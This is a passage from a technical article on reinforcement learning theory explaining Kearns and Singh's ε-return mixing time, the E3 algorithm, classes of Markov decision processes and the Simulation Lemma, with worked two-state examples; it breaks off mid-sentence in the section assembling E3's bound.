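# The ε-return mixing time in the E3 algorithm and what it assumes about recovery from bad actions

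## Background: learning by trial in an unknown environment

The ε-return mixing time measures how many steps a fixed way of acting needs before its average payoff comes close to its long-run value and stays there. Kearns and Singh defined it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to analyze E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), a learning algorithm they had first presented at a conference in 1998. E3 belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the payoffs. Such an agent is bound to take some bad actions, but Kearns and Singh proved that E3 still achieves a near-optimal average payoff in a reasonable number of steps. How useful that result is to the agent depends on whether it can recover from the bad actions it takes while learning.

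### States, actions and payoffs

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which has N states and k actions. For each pair of a state and an action, it has a list of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each state also has a payoff, possibly random, whose mean lies between 0 and R_max. (Many authors attach payoffs to state-action pairs instead. Kearns and Singh chose states for simplicity, and their results hold either way.) The agent always sees which state it is in, but at the start it does not know the mean payoffs or the N²k transition probabilities.

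A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Under a fixed policy the agent has no choices left to make, and the states follow one another as an ordinary random process. The T-step return of a policy π from a start state i is the expected average payoff per step over the first T steps:

U(π, i, T) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] / T

Here r₁ is the payoff on the first step, r₂ the payoff on the second, and so on. The asymptotic return U(π, i) is the limit of this quantity as T goes to infinity.

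The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose a "walking" policy takes ten steps without reward to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, then stays there. A "sitting" policy stays from the start in a state that gives 0.5 per step. The walking policy has a 10-step return of 0, a 20-step return of 0.5, a 100-step return of 0.9 and an asymptotic return of 1. The sitting policy has a return of 0.5 over every horizon, so it is better than walking over fewer than 20 steps and worse over more than 20.

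In the limit, the ten lean steps have no effect on the average. Kearns and Singh point out that averaging lets a learner recover from its "youthful mistakes". Discounted return, the other common criterion, does not, because it multiplies a payoff t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1 and so gives early losses the most weight. But averaging allows recovery only from losses that end, since a bad action that lowers every later payoff permanently lowers the average.

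### One unbroken run of experience

The difficulty of learning a good policy depends heavily on how the learner can access its environment. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes three cases. The easiest is a generative model, a simulator that produces a sample transition from any state the learner chooses. With a reset model, the learner must experience transitions in sequence, but it can stop and restart from a state drawn from a fixed distribution. In the hardest case, the learner has neither and must follow "one unbroken chain of experience" from wherever it starts.

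Kakade's example of easier access is a project on autonomous helicopters. The researchers recorded a human pilot flying the helicopter by remote control, fitted a model to the recordings, and used the model for planning. The pilot's skill gave them data from kinds of flight that they could not otherwise have sampled. A helicopter learning on its own in flight would be like the learner with a single run.

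For an agent learning by trial in an unknown environment, exploration and exploitation conflict. The agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and explores when it takes another action in the hope of learning something useful. With a simulator, exploring takes only computing time. On a single run there is no separate training period, as Kakade notes, and time that the agent spends improving its policy is often time it does not spend using it. Kearns and Singh point out that an agent that explores too little may never find the best behaviour, while one that explores too much may take far too long to get a good return.

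An exploratory action also moves the agent, which has to continue from whatever state it reaches. The time an experiment takes therefore includes the time needed to get back, if there is a way back.

### The form of a guarantee

Theorems about such learners usually guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's return is within ε of a benchmark after a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, N, k and perhaps other quantities. Researchers call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, trace the term to Dana Angluin and the underlying model to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning from labelled examples.

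"Probably" refers to δ. A learner estimates transition probabilities from a finite sample, which may be misleading, so there is always some chance of failure. "Approximately" refers to ε, which is needed because a finite sample also doesn't determine the probabilities exactly. A smaller ε or δ requires more steps, and the polynomial bound limits how many more. This bound rules out algorithms whose running time doubles with each added state. A polynomial of high degree can still be far too large for practical use, and Kearns and Singh concede this about their own polynomial.

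The benchmark, the return with which the theorem compares the learner's return, matters as much as the polynomial bound. It might be the best asymptotic return that any policy achieves from any state, the best among policies that reach their long-run average quickly, or the best still possible from the learner's current state. These can differ greatly in an environment with irreversible actions. A learner whose past actions have permanently lowered the return it can achieve may be within ε of the third benchmark but far below the other two.

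### Results before E3

Before 1998, no guarantee of this form existed for a learner with a single run in a general decision process. Most proven results were asymptotic and did not bound the number of actions the agent would need. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning algorithm, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, converges to the correct values if the agent visits every state infinitely often. As Kearns and Singh observe, that theorem does not specify how the agent should arrange the visits, so it leaves the conflict between exploration and exploitation unsolved. Other algorithms built a model of the environment from experience and planned with it, but their convergence proofs also relied on infinite exploration.

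Burnetas and Katehakis came closer in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (1997). They constructed policies whose total expected payoff grows at the best possible rate, assuming that the transition law is irreducible (defined below). This optimality is also asymptotic. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner later noted in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that the bounds for these policies hide an additive term exponential in the number of states, which a polynomial guarantee has to exclude.

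Finite bounds existed for special cases. In the chronology *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, the earliest entry for learning from a single thread of experience is a 1993 analysis by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons, which covers only deterministic environments. The nearest forerunner of E3 is Fiechter's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (1994), which adapts Valiant's framework to discounted return. With probability at least 1 − δ, Fiechter's algorithm produces in polynomial time a policy whose value from a fixed initial state is within ε of the optimum. The learner in this model can use a "reset" operation to interrupt the current sequence of actions and return to the initial state.

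Strehl and colleagues credit Fiechter with the first proof that efficient approximate learning is possible. But the proof assumes that the learner can recover from any bad action, because the learner has a reset button and the action's effects last only until the next reset.

### Four kinds of decision process

Without a reset, the learner can recover from a bad action only if the environment provides a way back. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) point out in *REGAL* that the agent might enter a state from which it cannot reach the states with the highest reward, so a guarantee measured against those states is impossible for decision processes in general. A guarantee therefore needs a weaker benchmark or a restricted class of environments.

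The standard restrictions use the idea of a recurrent class. Under a fixed policy, this is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and in which it can reach any state from any other. States outside every recurrent class are transient, meaning the process eventually stops visiting them. Every policy in a finite decision process has at least one recurrent class.

A decision process is irreducible if the agent can reach every state from every other state under every policy. An example is a process with two states in which every action leads to each state with probability one half, so the agent cannot avoid either state.

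A process is unichain if every policy settles into a single recurrent class, possibly after passing through some transient states. For example, suppose the irreducible pair just described gains a starting state from which every action leads into the pair. Nothing leads back to the starting state, so the process is no longer irreducible, but the agent ends up in the same recurrent class whatever it does. In a unichain process, a policy's asymptotic return is the same from every start state, so the best attainable average is the same wherever a bad action leaves the agent. Exploration is still difficult. Kearns and Singh stress that a unichain process may have policies that never visit some of the states, and that there may be no single policy that visits them all quickly.

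In a multichain process, some policy has two or more recurrent classes, so its return can depend on the starting state. The simplest case is a fork in which "left" leads permanently to one state and "right" to another. If the two states give different rewards, that single choice determines the agent's long-run average reward.

Finally, a process is communicating if for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. For example, suppose a process has two rooms, each with the actions "stay" and "cross". It is communicating because an agent can always get from either room to the other. It is also multichain, because the policy "stay in both rooms" has two recurrent classes. Removing "stay" from one room makes the process unichain. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) contains an example of the reverse change, in which adding one self-loop (an action that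 leaves the agent where it is) makes a unichain process multichain.

Mistakes in a multichain process can be permanent, as at the fork, or recoverable, as in the two rooms. A better dividing line is whether the process is weakly communicating, meaning that some set of states is closed and communicating and all other states are transient under every policy. This condition covers every unichain process and every communicating one, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. Bartlett and Tewari note that the optimal average return in a weakly communicating process is the same from every state, so a bad action delays the agent but does not reduce the average return it can achieve in the long run. The delay can still be long, and Auer and colleagues measure it by the diameter, which is the largest expected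 travel time between two states under the best policy for each trip. The diameter is finite when the process is communicating.

Stricter conditions also allow stronger guarantees. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, survey results for a variant of the problem with added safety constraints. Ignoring logarithmic factors, computationally efficient algorithms for this variant had achieved a total shortfall against the optimum of order √n after n steps under the strictest condition, and a larger shortfall, of order n^(2/3), under the weakly communicating condition.

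Different authors use the word "ergodic" for different conditions. Kearns and Singh apply it to a policy, meaning that the resulting process has a well-defined stationary distribution, and they call a decision process unichain when every policy is ergodic. Bartlett and Tewari call a decision process ergodic if it is irreducible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a process ergodic if a suitable policy leads from any state to any other, which is the communicating condition. Dewanto and Gallagher reserve the word for recurrent classes that are also aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state do not fall into a fixed cycle.

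Much of the confusion comes from whether the definition refers to "every" policy or "some" policy. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) draws attention to this difference. The "every" version is a far stronger requirement, but even the "some" version is hard for a physical system to meet. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and give a crashed helicopter as a counterexample. They complain that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality.

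### A two-state example

A small decision process with a good state G and a bad state B can show the difference between slow recovery and no recovery.

| State | Payoff | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | stay | G |
| G | 1 | try | B |
| B | 0 | stay or try | G with probability p, otherwise B |

The agent's choice matters only in G. In B, both actions have the same effect, so the agent cannot speed up its return.

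Suppose first that p is above 0. Under a policy that chooses "stay" in G, the agent settles in G, even if it starts in B. Under a policy that chooses "try", it keeps moving between the two states. Each policy has one recurrent class, so the process is unichain. It is also communicating, since "try" leads to B and waiting leads back. It is not irreducible, because an agent that starts in G and always chooses "stay" never visits B.

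When p = 0, no action leads out of B. The policy "stay" now has two recurrent classes, G alone and B alone, so the process is multichain and no longer weakly communicating. B is now a trap, meaning a set of states that no action can leave and whose best return is lower than what was available before entry. Both conditions are necessary. In a two-state example from Bartlett and Tewari, one state also has no exit, but it gives the higher reward, so an agent loses nothing by entering it.

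A learner that starts in G with no prior knowledge can find out what "try" does only by choosing it, and can learn p only by waiting in B. A long run of zeros there is compatible with both a very small p and p = 0.

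## How Kearns and Singh defined the ε-return mixing time

An agent that spends a long time in B has a low average payoff, even if it follows a policy whose long-run return is 1. A guarantee about average payoff over a finite number of steps has to allow for such delays. Kearns and Singh do this by measuring how long each policy takes to approach its long-run return, and by giving the learner more time when the policies it is compared with take longer.

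### Why a finite-time guarantee depends on mixing

Over a finite number of steps, there may be no single best policy, as with the policies "walking" and "sitting". Kearns and Singh call such policies "simply incomparable". They ask only that a learner compete with each policy in time comparable to that policy's mixing time.

Their Figure 1, a process with two states and only one action, shows why they don't require more. The reward is 0 in state 0 and R in state 1. On each step, the process moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability Δ, and it never leaves state 1. The asymptotic return is R from either state, but a process that starts in state 0 takes 1/Δ steps on average to reach state 1, and there is no reward until then.

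Any correct bound on the number of steps needed to guarantee a near-optimal average must include a quantity that grows as Δ shrinks. A bound n that depended only on N, k, R_max, ε and δ would stay the same however small Δ became. If n were one million and Δ were one in a hundred million, a process starting in state 0 would still be there after n steps with a probability of about 99%, having earned nothing, so the guarantee would be false. Knowing the process in advance would not help the learner, because there is only one action.

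Discounted return does not have this problem. Kearns and Singh show that all payoffs after the first (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(R_max/(ε(1 − γ))) steps are together worth at most ε. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 691 steps for every policy in every environment. Average return has no such fixed horizon because the millionth payoff counts as much as the first.

Kearns and Singh argue that, for average return, a learner that quickly found a policy with mixing time T could come within ε of that policy's asymptotic return in not much more than T steps. They consider it unreasonable to expect any learner to do so in far fewer steps, because the policy itself may need about T. But this lower limit depends on the start state. In Figure 1, a process that starts in state 1 earns R from the first step, however small Δ is. In the abstract, they call the mixing time of the optimal policy a lower bound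 on the number of actions any algorithm needs, which is true for the worst start state but can be false for others.

### The definition

Definition 5 applies to an ergodic policy π, whose asymptotic return U(π) is the same from every start state. Its ε-return mixing time is the smallest T such that

|U(π, i, T′) − U(π)| ≤ ε for every T′ ≥ T and every state i

The condition on T′ rules out a return that comes within ε of the limit and then moves away again. Because of the absolute value, a policy with unusually high early payoffs also needs time to mix. The inequality must hold from every start state i, including states the agent would never enter by following π from a better state.

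Figure 1 is the same process as the two-state example under the policy "stay", with B as state 0, G as state 1, Δ = p and R = 1. From G, "stay" earns 1 on every step, so its return equals its asymptotic return over any horizon. From B, the agent is still in B on step t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1), and it loses 1 on each step it spends there. The average shortfall over T steps is therefore

1 − U(stay, B, T) = [1 − (1 − p)^T] / (pT)

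When T is much larger than 1/p, the numerator is close to 1, so the shortfall is about 1/(pT). It falls to ε when T is about 1/(pε). For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the mixing time is 1,000 steps.

Kearns and Singh give the mixing time of Figure 1 as "on the order of 1/Δ" for small ε and Δ. This leaves out a factor of R/ε, where R is the payoff in the good state. The shortfall is R times as large as with a payoff of 1, so the mixing time is about R/(Δε). The omission doesn't matter if R and ε are constants and only Δ varies, but 1/Δ is just the average wait for the first payoff. In the example with p = 0.01, an agent that starts in B has an expected average payoff of only 0.37 after 100 steps. It needs another 900 steps, nearly all of them in G, to dilute the zeros from the beginning.

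### Comparison with ordinary mixing time

In probability theory, "mixing time" usually refers to the distribution over states. The standard definition, given in *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), is the smallest number of steps after which this distribution is within ε of the stationary distribution, whatever the start state. The stationary distribution is the one that another step leaves unchanged. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of states. Like the ε-return mixing time, this older notion uses the worst start state.

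Under "stay", the stationary distribution puts all its probability on G. An agent that started in B is still there after T steps with probability (1 − p)^T, which is also the distance between its distribution at that step and the stationary one. For p = 0.01, this distance falls below 0.1 after 230 steps, while the return takes 1,000 steps to come within 0.1 of its limit. The return takes longer because it averages over the whole run, including the early zeros, while the distribution describes only the agent's current state. The gap widens as ε shrinks, because the distribution's mixing time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and the return's grows in proportion to 1/ε.

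Lemma 1 in Kearns and Singh bounds the ε-return mixing time using the standard mixing time. Let T be the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of each state stays within ε/(N·R_max) of its stationary probability. Then the ε-return mixing time is at most 3·T·R_max/ε.

Kearns and Singh omit the proof, which is short. Each of the first T expected payoffs differs from the long-run average by at most R_max. After that, each of the N probabilities is off by at most ε/(N·R_max). The total excess equals the total shortfall, so the error in the expected payoff is at most ε/2. The average over T′ steps is then off by at most T·R_max/T′ + ε/2, which is no more than ε once T′ reaches 2·T·R_max/ε. The lemma's factor of 3 leaves some slack. For "stay" with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, T is 299 and the lemma gives a bound of 8,970 steps, about nine times the true value.

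The conversion works in one direction only, because the return can settle long before the distribution does. Kearns and Singh mention a policy that soon reaches a set of states with the same payoff but spreads out slowly within that set. For example, suppose two rooms both have a payoff of 1, and the agent crosses from one to the other with probability 0.0001 per step. The distribution takes about 8,000 steps to come within 0.1 of an even split. The return is exactly 1 from the first step, so the ε-return mixing time is 1.

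The distribution may also never settle. Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, point out that the ordinary mixing time is infinite when the states follow one another in a fixed cycle. In the two-state example with p = 1, the policy "try" alternates between G and B forever, so the agent's position after many steps still depends on where it started. But the policy's average payoff approaches 1/2, and for ε = 0.1 the ε-return mixing time is 4.

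### A bound from the bias span

A more direct bound uses the total payoff that an agent gains or loses by starting in one state instead of another. For a given policy, the bias h(i) of a state i is the long-run total of the differences between the payoffs received from i onwards and the average U(π). If R(i) is the mean payoff in state i, the bias satisfies

h(i) = R(i) − U(π) + E[h(next state)]

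Writing out this equation for each of T successive states and adding the results makes the intermediate biases cancel. What remains is

T · [U(π, i, T) − U(π)] = h(i) − E[h(state after T steps)]

The right-hand side is at most the bias span in absolute value, where the span is the largest bias minus the smallest. The T-step return therefore differs from the asymptotic return by at most the span divided by T. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) proves this bound for every policy. The ε-return mixing time is therefore at most span/ε, rounded up to a whole number.

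Under "stay", an agent that starts in B loses 1 per step for an average of 1/p steps and nothing afterwards. The span is therefore 1/p, and the bound is 1/(pε). For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 steps, which matches the exact calculation.

The span depends on how long the agent takes to get from place to place. For environments in which every policy keeps visiting every state, Boone shows that the span is at most the longest expected travel time multiplied by the range of the payoffs. "Stay" never returns to B, so this bound does not apply. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) gives a bound that covers such policies. It uses a central state, chosen to make the longest expected time to reach it under the policy as short as possible. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the span is at most four times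 this longest time.

Combined with the span bound, their result means that an ergodic policy can have a long ε-return mixing time only if the agent takes a long time to reach the central state from some other state. But slow travel between states doesn't always make the ε-return mixing time long. In the example of the two equally good rooms, the agent crosses very slowly without losing any return.

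### The effect of halving ε

Kearns and Singh state most of their results in terms of the ε-return mixing time, but they use the ε/2-return mixing time in a lemma about the accuracy of estimated models. In a footnote, they justify the switch by saying that the two times are "linearly related by standard eigenvalue arguments". This is not true in general, though it is true of "stay", whose mixing time for p = 0.01 rises from 1,000 to 2,000 steps when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

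For a counterexample, take a start state whose payoff is 0.75ε below the long-run return. On each step the process leaves it with probability p and moves to a second state, which pays exactly the long-run return forever. From the start state, the average shortfall over T steps is

0.75ε · [1 − (1 − p)^T] / (pT)

The shortfall is never more than 0.75ε, so the ε-return mixing time is 1. To reduce the shortfall to ε/2, the fraction must fall to 2/3, which takes about 0.87/p steps for small p. With p = 0.001, halving ε raises the mixing time from 1 to about 870. A smaller p makes the ratio of the two times arbitrarily large without changing ε or the number of states, so no polynomial in T, N and 1/ε bounds the mixing time at ε/2.

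Eigenvalue arguments do establish such a relation for ordinary mixing time. A lemma in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that the time to accuracy ε is at most ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ times the time to accuracy 1/4. Halving ε therefore raises the bound by the time to accuracy 1/4. In the counterexample, the distribution settles slowly, as these arguments would predict for small p. But the two states have such similar payoffs that the return is within ε anyway, and the slow settling affects the result only at a finer accuracy.

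The error is easy to repair by using the ε/2-return mixing time throughout the guarantee. Kearns and Singh already specify it as the input when they describe E3. The footnote is also a reasonable approximation for a fixed policy when ε is small compared with the payoff differences, because the mixing time is then roughly proportional to 1/ε.

### The recovery time inside the parameter

An agent that starts in G and follows "stay" earns 1 at every step and never visits B. B still determines the policy's mixing time, because Definition 5 covers every start state and so the mixing time includes the time to recover from B. In the expression 1/(pε), the factor 1/p is the average number of steps an agent takes to get from B back to G, and 1/ε is how many times longer the agent must run to bring its average loss per step down to about ε. If Definition 5 covered only agents that start in G, the mixing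 time of "stay" would be 1 for every p.

It makes sense to include B because a learner that has tested "try" has to carry out its next policy from there. The time "stay" takes from B is part of the time spent on experimenting, even though an agent that had always followed "stay" would never have spent it.

Zurek and colleagues provide independent evidence that the states a policy does not normally visit matter. They study a learner that cannot act and has only a fixed record of past transitions. Their example also has a good state that gives a reward of 1 and a bad state that gives 0. Each state has one action that never leaves it and another that leaves it with a small probability, so the best policy is to stay in the good state and leave the bad one. Even if the learner has an enormous record from the good state, with too few samples from the bad state it has a substantial chance of seeing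 no move between the two. It then cannot tell the actions apart, and may choose the action that occasionally leaves the good state and the one that never leaves the bad state, which gives a long-run return of 0.

No amount of data from the good state removes this danger, because the learner can still end up with a policy that has a very small chance of leaving that state. The learner does not know how to get back to the good state once it leaves. Zurek and colleagues prove that sampling the bad state in proportion to the expected return time is not always enough. Their algorithm succeeds with a number of samples proportional to the square of that time, ignoring logarithmic factors.

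Experimental estimates of mixing time can easily miss the worst-case start state. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) adopts Kearns and Singh's definition but reports an average over start states instead of the maximum, drawing those states from the ones the policy visits. The average is sensible for the paper's purpose, which is to measure how long it takes to evaluate a policy during normal operation. For "stay", however, this method would sample only G in the long run and give a mixing time of 1, even if an agent in B needed a million steps to recover.

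Riemer and colleagues also showed that the mixing time can be long even when the agent takes no bad actions. They joined seven Atari games into a single environment that moves the agent from one game to another after a fixed number of steps, whatever it does. Using policies that were already good at each game, they found that the mixing time grew roughly in proportion to both the number of games and the time spent in each, because the agent has to play all the games before its average return represents them fairly. For a common benchmark with six games and 50 million steps per game, they extrapolated that an average return accurate to 10% would take about 5 billion steps.

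### The best return among policies that mix within T

Definition 6 turns the mixing time into a benchmark. Let Π(T, ε) be the class of all ergodic policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. The benchmark is the best asymptotic return in this class:

opt(Π(T, ε)) = max U(π) over all π in Π(T, ε)

Kearns and Singh want a learner that, for every T, achieves a return within ε of opt in a number of steps polynomial in T. A larger T admits more policies, so opt can rise but not fall, but the learner also gets more time. If T is at least the mixing time of an asymptotically optimal policy, opt is the best long-run return in the environment.

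Under Definition 6, a policy that mixes slowly is left out of the class and has no effect on the others. Many later analyses instead depend on the longest mixing time of any policy, and Wang and colleagues question why the worst policy should affect the difficulty of learning the best one. A policy that recovers slowly also doesn't lower the benchmark if a faster one has the same long-run return. For example, if the agent could choose between a fast and a slow way out of B, a policy that took the fast way would be enough to keep the benchmark high.

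The benchmark falls when every good policy mixes slowly. In the two-state example, the agent's choice has no effect in B, so the only alternative to "stay" is "try". An agent that follows "try" spends one step in G and then an average of 1/p steps in B, so its asymptotic return is p/(1 + p). This return is poor when p is small, but "try" approaches it quickly. The largest deviation comes from starting in G and receiving a single early payoff of 1, and about ten steps are enough to bring that deviation within ε = 0.1. If "stay" mixes too slowly to remain in the class, "try" is still in it, and the benchmark falls to p/(1 + p).

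| p | Mixing time of "stay" (ε = 0.1) | opt for T = 100 | opt for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.0010 | 1 |

With T fixed at 100, opt is 1 for p = 0.1 but only about 0.001 for p = 0.001. The two cases differ only in the speed of recovery from B. In both, "stay" has an asymptotic return of 1, and an agent in G can earn 1 on every step. When p = 0.001, the guaranteed return of opt − ε is about −0.099, which every learner achieves because payoffs are never negative.

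Raising T to 10,000 brings "stay" back into the class and restores the benchmark to 1, but it also gives the learner a later deadline. The required T keeps growing as p shrinks. At p = 0, "stay" has two recurrent classes and is no longer ergodic, so Definition 5 in this form does not apply to it.

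## The E3 algorithm and why its bound grows with the mixing time

Kearns and Singh designed E3 to compete with opt(Π(T, ε)), the best asymptotic return among policies that mix within T steps. In the first version of their main theorem, the algorithm receives ε, δ, N, T and opt as inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's actual average payoff exceeds opt − ε after a number of steps and an amount of computation that are both polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, N, T and R_max. The bounds are also polynomial in the number of actions k, which Kearns and Singh omit because they treat it as a constant.

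### How E3 chooses its actions

E3 builds a model of the environment from experience, but only of the parts the agent has visited often. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to trust the estimates. The set of known states, S, is empty at the start.

In an unknown state, the agent does what Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. It takes the action it has tried least often in that state, breaking ties at random, and records the payoff and the next state. If a state becomes known after m visits, then some state must become known within N(m − 1) + 1 steps of wandering, because N states with at most m − 1 visits each account for at most N(m − 1) steps.

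In a known state, the agent plans with a partial model that contains the known states and one extra state, s₀, which represents all unknown states. Transitions between known states keep their estimated probabilities, and any remaining probability leads to s₀, which has payoff 0 and no exit. The model is therefore pessimistic about unknown states. Since real payoffs are never negative, a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its return in a partial model with exact probabilities. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* describes the algorithm in terms of costs and is similarly pessimistic, giving the extra state the maximum cost.

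The agent then makes two computations offline, meaning that it takes no steps in the environment while it calculates. The first finds the exploitation policy, which has the highest T-step return in the partial model. It works backwards from the last step. Let W_t(i) be the largest expected total payoff from step t to step T for an agent in state i at step t. Then

W_t(i) = R(i) + max over actions a of Σ_j P(j | i, a) · W_{t+1}(j)

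with W_{T+1} = 0 and with estimated values for the payoffs R and probabilities P. The best action may depend on the number of steps left as well as on the state. The computation takes on the order of N²T operations.

The second computation finds the exploration policy. It uses the same transitions, but the payoff is R_max in s₀ and 0 everywhere else, so a policy scores well by leaving the known states quickly. Kearns and Singh describe the result as the policy most likely to reach s₀ within T steps, but these payoffs reward time spent in s₀, which is slightly different. Suppose T is 10. A route certain to arrive on the last step scores R_max, while a route that has a 0.2 probability of arriving on the second step, and otherwise never arrives, scores 1.8·R_max. The computation would choose the second route, although it usually fails. Giving the R_max payoff only on the last step fixes this.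 Without that change, the chance of success could be lower than the proof requires by a factor of up to T.

The whole algorithm is then a loop:

1. In an unknown state, take the action tried least often there.
2. In a known state, compute both policies. If the exploitation policy has a T-step return of at least opt − ε/2 in the partial model, follow it for T steps.
3. Otherwise, follow the exploration policy for T steps.
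4. If either run reaches an unknown state, abandon the run and go back to wandering.

In the two-state example with p = 0.01, an agent that starts in G alternates between "stay" and "try". After each "try" it waits in B for an average of 100 steps, so it makes about 100 visits to B for every two to G, and B becomes known first. The partial model then contains only B and s₀. Neither gives a reward, so exploitation has a return of 0. But an agent in B reaches s₀ within 1,000 steps with probability above 0.9999, so the agent explores, which in B means waiting. When it returns to G, which is still unknown, it resumes wandering. Eventually G becomes known too, and the exploitation policy is to stay there.

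### The Simulation Lemma

The agent chooses its runs by their returns in an estimated model, so those returns have to be close to the true ones. Kearns and Singh call a model M̂ an α-approximation of the true process M if every mean payoff and every transition probability in M̂ is within α of its value in M. Their Simulation Lemma states that an α of the order of

(ε / (N·T·R_max))²

is small enough for the T-step return of a policy in M̂ to be within ε of its T-step return in M, from every start state.

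Small errors add up over T steps in two ways, and the proof must handle both. An error of α matters little for a transition with probability 0.5, but it can be many times the probability of a very rare transition. The proof therefore treats rare transitions, those with probability at most β, separately from all others.

From any state there are at most N rare transitions, so the chance of taking one on a given step is at most Nβ. Over T steps, the chance of taking at least one is at most NTβ. Paths that include one contribute at most NTβ·R_max to the return in M. In M̂ the same transitions may have probabilities up to α + β, so the contribution is at most NT(α + β)·R_max. Even if the model is completely wrong about these paths, the resulting error is no more than

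N·T·(α + 2β)·R_max

On the remaining paths, every transition has a probability above β, so an error of α changes that probability by a fraction of at most α/β. The probability of a path is a product of T such factors, so the model's estimate of it lies between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T times the true probability. For the return to be accurate, T·α/β must be at most about ε/R_max.

A larger β makes the second error smaller but the first one larger. Kearns and Singh choose β = √α. The first condition then requires √α to be at most about ε/(N·T·R_max), and the second is less strict. Squaring the first condition gives the lemma's bound on α.

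The lemma depends on T because a longer run has more opportunities to take a rare transition, and its estimated probability is a product of more slightly wrong transition probabilities. Kearns and Singh state the lemma only for policies whose ε/2-return mixing time is at most T, but the argument doesn't depend on mixing and holds for any policy that runs for T steps.

Later work has shown that the square is an artefact of this proof. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replace the true transition probabilities by the estimated ones at one step of the path at a time, and find that an accuracy of ε/(N·T·R_max) is enough. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, went further and found the exact worst case. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right. Let q be half the sum of the errors in the next-state probabilities from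 any one state. Dividing their bound on the total payoff by T, the error in the T-step return is at most

1 − [1 − (1 − q)^T] / (qT)

The process that attains this bound has a state where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 1 at each step. In the faulty model, the agent moves from that state with probability q per step to a state with reward 0 and no exit. When qT is small, the error is about qT/2, so with T = 1,000, a q of about 0.0002 gives an error of 0.1. For the same T and error, the formula in the 1998 lemma, with constants dropped and N = 2, requires an accuracy of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

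Lobel and Parr's result also shows which part of the dependence on T is real. A planner that looks T steps ahead needs transition probabilities accurate to the order of 1/T, because an error of that size can ruin a substantial part of the run. The slowly recovering policies in the two-state example have a long T, so even a tiny error matters.

### How many trials make a state known

To estimate a probability to within α from repeated trials takes on the order of 1/α² of them. This follows from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. With the α of the Simulation Lemma, the number of times the agent must try each action before a state counts as known is

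m_known = O((N·T·R_max/ε)⁴ · Var_max · log(1/δ))

where Var_max is the largest variance of the payoff in any state. T now appears to the fourth power: the lemma squares it, and the sampling bound squares it again.

Var_max is 0 in an environment with fixed payoffs, such as the two-state example, so the formula, taken literally, would require no trials there. The agent still has to estimate the transitions, so the Var_max factor should never be less than about 1. With a factor of 1, N = 2, T = 1,000, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, m_known is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

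### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

An accurate partial model is of little use if the high payoffs lie in states it doesn't cover. The second main lemma guarantees that the agent then has a good chance of leaving the states it does cover.

Let U*(i, T) be the highest T-step return that any policy achieves from state i in the real environment. For a known state i and the slack of ε/2 that the algorithm uses, at least one of two things is true:

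- some policy in the exact partial model has a T-step return from i of at least U*(i, T) − ε/2;
- some policy reaches s₀ from i within T steps with a probability of at least ε/(2R_max).

The proof divides the T-step paths of the policy that achieves U*(i, T) into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. The staying paths have the same probabilities and payoffs in the partial model as in the real environment, so if the first alternative fails, they contribute less than U*(i, T) − ε/2. The leaving paths must then contribute more than ε/2. No path has an average payoff above R_max, so the probability of leaving is more than (ε/2)/R_max.

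The agent can check which alternative applies because both computations use only the partial model. If the unknown states within T steps of i could not raise the return by more than ε/2, the agent can ignore them for this run. Otherwise, the best policy must reach them reasonably often, and an exploration policy can reach them at least as often.

This comparison covers only the next T steps. A valuable state that takes 10,000 steps to reach has no effect on U*(i, 1,000), so an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead may never look for it. T is also the length of a run, so a failed exploration can waste T steps.

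### Assembling the bound

The agent can spend at most about N·m_known steps wandering before every state is known. Each exploration run has a chance of at least ε/(2R_max) of producing a step of wandering, so on the order of

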